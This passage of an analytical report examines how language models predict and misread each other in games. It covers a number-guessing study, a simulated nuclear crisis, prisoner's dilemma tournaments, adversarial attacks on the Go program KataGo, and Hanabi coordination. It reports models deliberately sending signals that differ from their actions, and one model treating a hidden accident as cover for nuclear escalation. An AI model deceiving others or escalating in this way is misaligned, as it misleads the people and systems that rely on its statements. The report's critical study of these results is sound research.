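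Kim gave 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google three versions of the prompt, which described the opponents as humans, "other AI models" or "AI models like you". Each model answered each version 50 times, for a total of 4,200 trials. Twenty-one models guessed clearly lower against AI models than against humans. Among these 21, the median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI.

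A guess of 20 is sensible against humans. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) lists average human guesses of about 37 in a laboratory and 25, 22 and 19 in three newspaper contests, so the winning numbers were about 24, 17, 15 and 13.

Against machines, 0 is a good guess only if most of the others also guess near 0. Suppose ten models play and nine of them guess 9, which was Claude Sonnet 4.5's median guess against other AI models. If the tenth guesses 0, the average is 8.1 and the winning number is two-thirds of that, or 5.4. The tenth model loses because 0 is 5.4 away from the winning number, while 9 is only 3.6 away. When everyone else names the same positive number, 0 beats that number only if more than a quarter of the players choose 0. Even then, a guess between the two may do better.

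Kim's models never played each other, but their median guesses against other AI models give an estimate of what would have happened. If all 28 had entered one contest with those guesses, the average would have been 7.8 and the winning number 5.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have won with a guess of 5. GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the others that guessed 0 would have lost because they overestimated how many models would do the same. The older models raised the average, and GPT-3.5 Turbo guessed 50. A contest between today's models might well end nearer 0, but Kim collected his data in October 2025, and all three companies have since released newer models.

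### Does a lower guess show self-awareness?

Kim interprets the difference between guesses as evidence of self-awareness, in the limited sense that a system models its own decisions. He also concludes that the models rank themselves as more rational than other AIs, and other AIs as more rational than humans.

He classifies a model as self-aware if it guesses lower against AIs than against humans, so all 21 self-aware models do this by definition. A model could produce the same difference by combining two claims from its training data, that people in this game guess well above 0 and that computers are logical. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that people also expect language models to play rationally, so a person could guess lower against a model without recognising himself in it.

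The comparison between "other AI models" and "AI models like you" is better evidence, since only the second refers to the model itself. The median difference among the 21 models was 0, and the average was 1.15 points. Twelve of the models already had a median guess of 0 against other AIs, so they had little room to go lower. The average guess was still lower against "AI models like you" for 20 of the 21, so the words "like you" probably have some effect.

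That effect may come from the label alone. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), models chose how much to contribute to a common pool. Telling them they were playing against themselves, instead of "another AI agent", changed their contributions in five or six of nine prompt pairings. When told this, most models contributed less if their instructions stressed the collective good and more if the instructions were selfish. A stable view of themselves as especially rational would not obviously produce this pattern.

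Guesses above 0 also fail a basic test of self-prediction, because 0 is the only guess that is a best reply to itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median guess against models like itself was 7.5. If those models also guess 7.5, the winning number is close to 5, so a model that had correctly predicted its own behaviour would have guessed lower. The models that chose 0 pass the test, but they could have done so by repeating the textbook answer. Kim could have distinguished self-prediction from recall by asking each model to forecast its own guesses and comparing the forecasts with its 50 answers.

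## What happened when language models faced each other in a simulated nuclear crisis?

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play each other in pairs as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Kim's models had only guessed what other models would do, without playing against them. Each pair of Payne's models played six games, and each model played one more against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns.

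### The rules

On each turn, each model first assessed the situation, its rival's honesty and its own forecasting ability. It then forecast the rival's next action. Finally, it publicly stated what it intended to do (its signal) and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides did this at the same time, without seeing each other's choices.

The models chose from 30 actions, adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. They saw only a description of each action, but each also had a hidden number:

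| Level | Actions |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return to the positions held before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | From diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear alerts, a demonstration explosion, nuclear threats |
| 450 to 725 | Limited nuclear strikes |
| 850 and 950 | Threats of an all-out nuclear attack |
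| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the rival's capital and population |

The side that chose the higher level gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a lead of five points won the game. Twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won. The other nine could run to 40 turns.

Any action at level 125 or above on the ladder had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, which raised the action by one to three steps. Only the side that suffered the accident knew about it. Each model could see its rival's signals and actions from the last five turns, plus a longer record of the worst mismatches between signals and actions.

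A rival saw each signal and the action it accompanied only after the turn was over. A false signal therefore couldn't mislead the rival about that action, only about what to expect later.

### How well the models read each other

In the table, bias is the average amount by which a model's forecasts were too high or too low. An action matches its signal if they are within 50 points of each other.

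| Model | Average forecast error | Bias | Action matched signal | Action went further | Action fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 6 too high | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 43 too low | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 55 too high | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

The forecast errors must cover the whole tournament, although Payne says in the main text that they come from the open-ended games. They are based on about 650 forecasts, and two forecasts per turn over the tournament's 329 turns makes 658.

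The errors are hard to compare because the levels are unevenly spaced. A model that forecasts a border incursion (50) when its rival launches all-out conventional war (100) is only 50 points off, while one that confuses two neighbouring kinds of nuclear strike is off by 125 or 150. Errors therefore tend to be smaller against a rival that stays low on the scale. GPT-5.2 made 80 of its roughly 280 forecasts in a game against itself in which neither side went above 125, which probably lowered its average error. A comparison with a simple rule, such as predicting that the rival will repeat its last action, would also help.

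The uneven scale also affects how often signals and actions appear to match. Below level 200, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500, 70% of its actions went further than it had signalled, and above 500, 60% did. Payne concludes that Claude built trust when the stakes were low and exploited it when they were high. But a match is much easier at low levels, where a 50-point difference can span six or seven steps, than among the nuclear strikes, where a difference of one step counts as a mismatch. Grouping turns by the action taken exaggerates the pattern further, because a very aggressive action leaves little room on the scale for a higher signal.

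Some of Claude's mismatches between signal and action were clearly deliberate. On turn 40 of one game against GPT-5.2, it signalled level 175 but acted at level 850, six steps higher. An accident could explain at most three of those steps.

### How GPT-5.2's restraint misled its rivals

The most striking misreading came in a scenario called Regime Survival, in which each side was told in its briefing that the other was trying to overthrow its government. GPT-5.2 faced Gemini with a limit of 20 turns. According to Payne, GPT-5.2 threatened more than it carried out over the first 18 turns. On turn 17, however, it signalled the forward deployment of nuclear weapons (175) and carried it out. On turn 18 it signalled a nuclear threat (350) but carried out only a conventional assault (80).

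Before turn 19, Gemini noted this gap between GPT-5.2's words and actions. It wrote that the threats had to be a bluff, because GPT-5.2 feared Gemini's nuclear superiority and an all-out nuclear attack would be economic suicide. It forecast all-out conventional war (level 100).

GPT-5.2 chose multiple nuclear strikes, level 725. It reasoned that it was behind on territory with only one more turn to come, and that Gemini was about to expand its own nuclear attacks. It said its strikes would be limited to military targets and would avoid population centres. Then an accident raised the action by three steps, the most the rules allowed, to an attack on Gemini's capital and population. Gemini's forecast was 625 points below GPT-5.2's choice and 900 below the final action. Payne gives the choice as level 1000 in some footnotes, but his main text and other footnotes make clear that it was 725.

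Payne writes that GPT-5.2 "weaponized" its reputation for restraint, though he leaves open whether it did so intentionally. The details of this game suggest that it didn't. GPT-5.2's last signal was 725, the same as the action it chose. In the reasoning Payne quotes, GPT-5.2 expected Gemini to escalate and did not count on surprising it.

Gemini mistakenly used turns when GPT-5.2 still had time to recover to predict what GPT-5.2 would do when it had almost none left. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, restraint in earlier rounds is weak evidence of restraint in the last one. Gemini had the same information about the deadline as GPT-5.2, and needed to predict how GPT-5.2's choices would depend on the time left.

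GPT-5.2's rivals made similar errors in three other games:

| Scenario and rival | Turn | Level the rival forecast | Level GPT-5.2 chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime Survival, Gemini | 19 of 20 | 100 | 725 |
| First Strike, Gemini | 5 of 15 | 350 | 950 |
| Standoff, Claude | 11 of 12 | 250 | 850 |
| Resource Race, Claude | 15 of 15 | 80 | 450 |

In the First Strike game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might hide preparations for a real attack, but it still forecast only another threat. Another accident then turned GPT-5.2's final warning into an all-out attack. In the Standoff game, Claude was 3.98 points ahead and thought GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening because it hadn't carried out an earlier threat. GPT-5.2 won the game by escalating on that turn. In the Resource Race, Claude based its forecast on five turns in which GPT-5.2 had done exactly what it signalled.

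### Deception mistaken for poor self-control

GPT-5.2 also misread its rivals. In an open-ended game about a rising and a declining power, which GPT-5.2 lost decisively, Claude repeatedly went further than it had signalled. On turn 7 GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", judging that Claude either failed to anticipate how its actions would look or couldn't control its own escalation. Payne believes that Claude was exceeding its signals on purpose and that GPT-5.2, which valued consistency, was projecting its own way of thinking onto Claude.

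This kind of mistake matters because the two explanations call for different responses. Restraint may calm a rival that has lost control but encourage one that is testing how far it can go.

GPT-5.2's explanation was more reasonable than it looks, because there were 46 accidents, spread over 18 of the 21 games. Based on the percentages in the first table, the models went further than they had signaled about 105 times. If those percentages count the final action, including the effect of any accident, as Payne's account of turn 19 does, accidents could explain up to 46 of the 105 cases. Claude also had an accident by turn 5 of a game against GPT-5.2 in the same family of scenarios. If it was the same game, GPT-5.2 was partly right that Claude couldn't control its escalation.

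No model told its rival that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts invited models to consider doing so. After one of its own accidents, Claude wrote that its rival's ignorance of the accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move. A model that had had accidents itself had good reason to suspect that its rival might have too, but in the examples Payne gives, models attributed a rival's accident to its character or intentions. He compares this to the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances.

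### Nuclear use without concessions

The next table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level. Self-play games count twice, once for each side.

| Model | 450 or above | 850 or above | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne calls any action at level 450 or above "tactical nuclear use" and finds at least one such action in 95% of games. That range includes levels 850 and 950, which are threats, so the figure may include games in which nobody used a nuclear weapon. Each game also contained many actions, and his other figures imply that between 4% and 11% of all actions were at level 450 or above.

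Gemini voluntarily chose all-out nuclear war (level 1000) once, on turn 4 of a First Strike game against GPT-5.2, although Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reported that no model did so. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out attacks resulted from accidents, and Claude never reached level 1000.

No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action they took was returning to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times (6.9% of cases). Payne suggests that training may make models unable to give in, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

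The game's rules are a simpler explanation. A side that chose a lower level than its rival lost territory, so a concession helped the rival unless the rival conceded at least as much. Refusing to yield was also less dangerous than in chicken, because the rules led to mutual disaster only if both sides chose level 1000 on the same turn. A side that launched an all-out attack alone gained territory. Nuclear exchanges destroyed both sides' forces, but territory decided the winner.

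This may also help explain why nuclear threats seldom worked. After an action at level 125 or above, the rival de-escalated on the next turn only 25% of the time. We would need to know how often rivals de-escalated after other actions to judge whether threats had any effect.

The self-play games gave mixed results on whether two sides that trust each other's threats are more careful. Two copies of Claude generally rated each other as credible, yet their game went nuclear by turn 4 and ended on turn 7. One copy was 3.95 points behind on turn 5, then won by jumping to level 850 while the other chose 350. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but they played all 40 turns without going above 125. The effect of credibility seems to depend on what a rival is credibly prepared to do, although each model played itself only once.

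### Did the deadlines cause the change?

In games against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four that were open-ended but won six of eight with a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games, there would have been about a 3% chance that all six were deadline games. So the reversal is probably not luck, but the deadlines may not have caused it.

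The deadline games also used different scenarios, as Payne acknowledges. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power, but the First Strike briefing warned of an imminent nuclear attack and claimed that whoever struck first would probably survive. The Regime Survival briefing told the models that defeat would end their nation's independence and that they had to consider "all options".

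GPT-5.2's reasoning in the Resource Race supports the deadline explanation. On the last turn, it wrote that it was behind, had "no future turn to recover" and would certainly lose unless it used nuclear weapons. In the First Strike game, however, it chose level 950 with ten turns left, so the threat described in the briefing may have mattered more than the deadline. The models also knew that the open-ended games would stop after 40 turns, but two copies of GPT-5.2 reached that limit without escalating sharply, even though one was behind.

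The obvious way to test the effect of a deadline would be to play the same scenario many times with and without one. Payne mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in the First Strike scenario without an enforced deadline, but his list of open-ended games doesn't include it.

### How much of the reasoning was spontaneous?

On every turn, the prompts asked the models to judge the rival's credibility, estimate how well the rival could predict them, forecast its next move, and explain how their own action related to that forecast. Payne says that the models reasoned about each other's beliefs without being prompted to, but the games show only that models can reason about a rival when asked. Payne also says that the models deceived each other spontaneously. The prompts required them to give a signal and an action separately, but the models chose whether to make the two match, and they differed in how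 often they did.

Some of the models' apparent insights came from their briefings. GPT-5.2 described Gemini as prone to erratic, dramatic gestures, with a dangerously high tolerance for risk. GPT-5.2's intelligence briefing had used nearly the same words about the other side's leader, though Payne presents the assessment as one that emerged naturally. Gemini wrote that its "intuitive with bravado" style was a deliberate tool, but it took that phrase from the profile of the leader it was playing.

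The briefings can't explain every difference between the models, since all three played both leaders. In their written reasoning, Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy on 29% of turns, Claude on 14% and GPT-5.2 on none.

### Replies and other tests

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, a reply to Payne's study, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that calling games between models "wargaming" is a category error, because wargames traditionally study how people decide, as in RAND's game with human players and autonomous weapons. This objection weakens any conclusion drawn from games between models about how governments would act in a crisis. It matters less here, because this report is about how AI systems would read each other.

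Payne has published his code and full results, but nobody appears to have published an independent replication. All three developers have since released newer models.

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran simulated conflicts with earlier language models, including Meta's Llama-2 Chat and versions of ChatGPT and Claude, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

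That summary of the results comes from *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight newer models with written scenarios instead of a game. In 76 of the scenarios, a model had to advise a nuclear-armed state in a crisis. It could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. The model most willing to recommend nuclear use did so in 1.9% of its answers. In Payne's games, at least 41% of the actions were at level 125 or above. The two studies measured somewhat different things, and only GPT-5.2 was in both. But the gap suggests that a model's willingness to threaten or use nuclear weapons depends heavily on the situation, for example on whether it is competing with a rival for territory or answering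 a single question.

Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the options in random order. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the crisis prompts. The language a model reasons in can also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne's games were all in English. Jensen and colleagues report that paper's finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

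This instability is a serious problem because each pair of models in the tournament played only six games across several scenarios. A different choice on one turn changes what both models see on the next, so two runs of the same game could soon diverge. In a second run, Gemini might forecast GPT-5.2's final move correctly, or GPT-5.2 might not escalate at all.

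## Does a difference in design make misreading likelier?

In Payne's nuclear crisis games, GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's misleading signals to poor self-control, and Payne thought GPT-5.2 was projecting its own way of thinking onto its rival. This explanation rests on the hypothesis that a model that expects others to reason as it does will misread a rival trained differently by another developer. Some of Kim's models may have made the same mistake when they guessed 0 as if most other models would too.

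Self-play encourages this expectation. A program trained only against copies of itself can use its own policy as an opponent model, and during training that model is exactly right. Against a machine from another maker, the same model is only a guess. Its error depends on how much the two machines differ, and the resulting harm depends on whether the program can correct the error in time.

### How much language models differ

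Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 language models from seven developers in 51,906 trials across 38 games. Most trials lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included the number of rounds and the history of play so far.

In the ten games that Affonso counts as tests of cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. Other scores varied much less. Coordination scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, and scores for strategic depth, which came from games such as number guessing, ranged from 0.54 to 0.90.

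Some of the gap in cooperation between GPT-5 Nano and Opus 4.6, the two extremes, may come from their different opponents. GPT-5 Nano was in a group of 16 mostly cheap models that played each other as well as fixed programs such as tit for tat, while Opus 4.6 was in a group of nine more capable models that played only the fixed programs. But the two models also responded very differently to cooperation. Right after an opponent cooperated, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1%.

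These results suggest that a machine that assumes its rival reasons as it does will make mistakes mainly in games that mix conflict with a common interest. But systems with similar scores can still make different moves. The two vehicle fleets in the first section scored equally well in their own tests but could still crash when they met.

Two models can also behave alike for most of a match and then differ in the last round. In the ninth of ten rounds, Opus 4.6 cooperated 56% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 54%. In the last round, when nobody could retaliate, Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro never did. If Opus 4.6 cooperated in that round because it expected Gemini 3 Pro to do the same, it would get nothing in the prisoner's dilemma.

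### Why yesterday's opponent model is unreliable

Affonso concludes that a model's developer is the best predictor of how cooperative it is, but judging by his published rates, differences between developers account for only about 40% of the variance between models. Rates ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% among OpenAI's models and from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's. He also compared the wording of about 41,500 explanations that the players gave for their moves. Anthropic's models wrote similarly to one another, but among the remaining models, those from the same developer were no more alike in wording than those from different developers.

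Many of the differences within a company are between generations. Affonso describes a fall from 50.3% to 1.5% at OpenAI, but this compares a model from the Mini line with one from the smaller Nano line. Comparing models within the same line still shows large changes:

| Product line | Cooperation rate, older to newer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% |
| OpenAI full size | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
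| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |
| Anthropic Opus | Claude 4.5 70.4%, Claude 4.6 71.5% |

A rival that relied on an outdated opponent model could lose a lot. Affonso measured how often each model cooperated after its opponent had cooperated and after its opponent had defected. If those rates held in a long prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the first section, a rival would average the following amounts per round:

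| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Rival always cooperates | Rival always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 2.17 | 1.06 |
| GPT-5.3 | 34.0% | 1.8% | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | 1.94 | 1.19 |

A rival that had learned to cooperate with GPT-4.1 would earn less than half as much by cooperating with GPT-5.3, and would do slightly better by always defecting. If it then kept defecting against GPT-5.4, it would miss out on 0.75 points per round. The rates in the table are averages over several games and opponents, so the exact payoffs are only illustrative.

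### Three companies' models in one tournament

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, had language models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma in seven tournaments. Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round, so no player knew which round would be the last. Each tournament had five phases, and players that scored well in one phase had more copies in the next. The last tournament included models from three companies, and its matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round. The table shows how often these models cooperated after each possible result of the previous round.

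| Model | Both had cooperated | Only the opponent had defected | Only the model had defected | Both had defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% |

An opponent can hardly tell these models apart while both sides cooperate, so it learns little from a long peaceful record about how each will respond to a first defection. If it defects once and expects forgiveness, it will be right about Claude more often than not, but Gemini will retaliate about nine times in ten.

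In another tournament, where each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, Gemini cooperated in only 2% of its moves and GPT-4o mini in 96%. Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase. One of GPT-4o mini's explanations mentioned the 75% chance but still expressed hope that cooperation would "foster trust". GPT-4o mini may have assumed that others were as cooperative as it was, or it may just have given too little weight to how soon the match was likely to end. Payne and Alloui-Cros didn't collect forecasts that could settle this.

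The last tournament also contains evidence against the hypothesis. One player, a program, used Bayes' rule to infer which of four types its opponent was: tit for tat, always cooperate, always defect, or cooperate until the opponent defects and then always defect. None of these types was a language model, yet the program tied with Gemini for the most copies at the end, so a rough model of a different design can evidently be enough to do well. The three language models also cooperated in 93% to 96% of their moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros think Gemini cooperated more because it recognised that its opponents weren't simple programs, but this tournament also had fewer programs that defect without provocation.

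Affonso's study also included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-4o mini was again the more cooperative. The order was reversed in the next generation, with cooperation rates of 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Cooperation also varied with the setting. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88% of its moves in one of the earlier tournaments and in 50% in Affonso's games. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so chance may explain some of their results.

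### Did mixed pairs do worse than matched pairs?

Affonso's 16 cheaper models played against each other and against copies of themselves. Most cooperated with other models about as much as with their own copies, or less. Cooperative models cooperated less than usual against opponents that tended to defect.

This doesn't show that the mixed pairs misread each other. A tit-for-tat player will cooperate in all ten rounds with its own copy but only once with an opponent that always defects, even if it predicts both perfectly. Affonso's cross-play results measure cooperation, not how accurately the models predict each other. They also don't show how the nine more capable models would treat each other, because those models played only fixed programs.

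### A weak Go player that beat a superhuman one

A strong AI system can still be vulnerable to an unfamiliar rival. In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones to enclose territory, and they can capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, an open-source program that learned mainly by self-play, is far better at Go than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to defeat it.

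Programs like KataGo choose a move by searching through possible continuations, using a neural network to suggest moves for both sides. In effect, KataGo treats its opponent as if it would play the same way. The attacker's search used its own network for its own moves and KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This gave the attacker the right model of its opponent, while KataGo was wrongly using its own network to predict an opponent that played differently.

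Wang and colleagues let the attacker run KataGo's network on any position, but not read its weights. The attacker trained against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game too early, but this worked only when KataGo used little or no search. After Wang and colleagues blocked the trick, a second attacker found another weakness, luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. This attacker won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo took 4,096 search steps per move, more than enough to beat the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo took 10 million steps. The second attacker loses to human amateurs, and training it took 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

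KataGo's false assumption about its opponent was probably not the main reason it lost. For most of a typical lost game, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. It misjudged the position itself, regardless of its opponent. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without using a program to predict the bot's replies. Self-play may have left the weakness in place because KataGo's copies shared it and so rarely exploited it.

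### Other Go programs and attempted defences

The attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It had no further training for these games and still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies. People did much better with the same strategy. The Go expert beat Leela Zero, and other players beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' project website, also lists Golaxy as vulnerable. All these programs shared the weakness, but the attacker's skill at exploiting it was mostly specific to KataGo.

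KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions like those in the attack. The original attacker then lost almost every game. But Wang and colleagues trained it further, using about half as much computing as before, and it started winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, repeated this with later versions of KataGo, and *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, gives one further result:

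| Version of KataGo | Search steps per move | Games won by a retrained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the table doesn't show that KataGo became easier to beat. Tseng and colleagues also found a new attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 search steps per move.

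In their second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against an attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the attackers it had trained against, but the ninth attacker, which it had not trained against, won 42% of games even at 65,536 steps. The defence gave some protection against a separately trained attacker, which won 81% of games at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096.

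The newest version Tseng and colleagues tested was from May 2024, so their experiments can't show whether later versions are harder to beat.

### Similar machines can fail together

In their third defence, Tseng and colleagues changed the network's design. All the vulnerable programs seemed to use convolutional networks, which build up a picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such networks might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule would fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can compare distant parts of the board directly.

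The new program had the same weakness. A retrained attacker won 78% of games against it at 65,536 steps, and the original attacker won 2.5% at 512 steps without having trained against it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause but can't rule out a more general problem with neural networks. Two developers can therefore use different kinds of network and still build systems with the same weakness.

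Wang and colleagues warn that someone could develop an attack on an open-source system and then use it against a closed one. Keeping a system secret may therefore not protect it. A military rival, for example, might not need a copy of an interceptor's software if an openly available system had learned in a similar way.

Similarity can also cause trouble when neither side is looking for weaknesses. Suppose two copies of a program that never randomises play chicken, and the situation looks the same to both. They will make the same choice, so one can't yield while the other holds. Two different programs might choose differently. Similarity also didn't prevent escalation between the two copies of Claude in Payne's games.

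A machine can also learn how a different design behaves. The Go attacker was a far weaker player than KataGo overall, but learned to beat it through practice. That practice required unlimited access to KataGo's network and the equivalent of more than 2,000 days of computing on a single high-end graphics processor. An interceptor that meets an unknown rival only once can't practice against it beforehand and has no access to its network.

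### How to isolate the effect of design

A fair test would have systems A and B each forecast both systems' moves in the same recorded matches. The researchers would also have to hide which system was playing, because telling a model that it faces itself can change its behaviour.

It isn't enough to check whether A predicts its own copy better than it predicts B, because B might be harder for anyone to predict. Suppose the average errors, in percentage points, were as follows:

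| Forecaster | Error when forecasting A | Error when forecasting B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 |
| B | 12 | 22 |

The mismatch in design has no effect on the average error here. A is off by 20 points about B and 10 about its own copy, and these errors alone seem to support the hypothesis. But B is off by 12 points about A and 22 about its own copy, so the errors add up to 32 both across designs and within them. If B's error about its own copy were 12, the errors within designs would add up to only 22, and the mismatch would add 5 points to the average error.

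Even this test would compare systems from different makers, which differ in training data, size and training method all at once. To isolate one of these, researchers would have to train pairs of systems that differ only in that respect. Tseng and colleagues came close to isolating the type of network, but they measured how often a program lost, not how well it predicted its rival. Researchers have compared self-play with cross-play in the cooperative card game Hanabi, but scores alone don't show what each player predicted.

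None of the studies in this section made the full comparison of forecasts. Payne's nuclear games contain much of the data needed for it, since three companies' models forecast each other's actions and those of their own copies, and he has published the full results. But each model played its own copy only once, and GPT-5.2 might seem good at predicting its own copy only because that game stayed calm and was easy to predict.

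## How can machines settle on one outcome without a shared convention?

In the game of chicken, two machines can predict each other correctly and still fail to settle on one outcome. The same problem arises in Bach or Stravinsky, where two people want to go to a concert together, but A prefers Bach and B prefers Stravinsky. Machines could face this problem when they need to share a radio protocol and each maker prefers the one its own equipment already uses.

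| Bach or Stravinsky | B goes to Bach | B goes to Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| A goes to Bach | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A goes to Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The game has one equilibrium where both players go to Bach, one where both go to Stravinsky, and a third where both choose at random. If B goes to Bach with probability *q*, A's expected payoff is 2*q* from Bach and 1 − *q* from Stravinsky. These are equal when *q* is one third, so in the random equilibrium B goes to Bach one time in three. By the same reasoning, A goes to Stravinsky one time in three.

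Each player therefore insists on its favourite two thirds of the time. Both insist in 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of games and both give way in 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so they end up at different concerts in 5/9 of games. Each averages only two thirds of a point. If one always gave way, it would get 1 point and the other would get 2, so both would be better off.

### What could stand out to a machine?

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people often settle on the same outcome without communicating. He asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they hadn't arranged a place, and a common answer was Grand Central Station. Schelling called such a choice a focal point, meaning one that stands out for reasons other than its payoff and that each person expects to stand out to the other.

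Two machines with different training can share a focal point only if both can observe it and both single it out in the same way. A machine that has never learned about New York, for example, has no reason to single out Grand Central as a meeting place. A rule such as "choose the first option on the list" also fails if the machines receive the list in different orders.

Sometimes the payoffs make one option stand out. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers, and both get 1 point if they choose the same one. If the levers have no labels, the strangers can only guess, and they match one time in ten. If one lever is worth 0.9 points instead of 1, both should choose it, because it is the only one they can both identify. Guessing among the other nine would earn them 1/9 of a point on average,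 or about 0.11.

The payoffs in Bach or Stravinsky don't single out either concert. Swapping both the players and the concerts gives exactly the same game, so any argument from the payoffs for going to Bach is equally an argument for going to Stravinsky. The machines need something from outside the game to break the tie, such as a coin toss that both can see, and they also need to agree on what heads means.

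### Hanabi and the trouble with self-play

The card game Hanabi shows how badly self-play can prepare a machine for an unfamiliar partner. The players work together to lay down cards of five colours in numerical order, for a maximum score of 25. Each player sees everyone's cards except its own, and has to learn about its own from its partner's hints and actions. A hint points out all the cards of one colour or number, but partners can also give it a private meaning. For example, a hint of "blue" might mean "play the first card from the left", according to *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023). (Zero-shot coordination means coordinating with a new partner without any practice together.)

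Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the design of the neural network and the random numbers that started the training. They then tested each agent with its own training partner and with the other agents from the same method:

| Training method | Score with its own partner | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
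| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The agents in the top row were nearly perfect with their own partners and almost useless with other agents' partners. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

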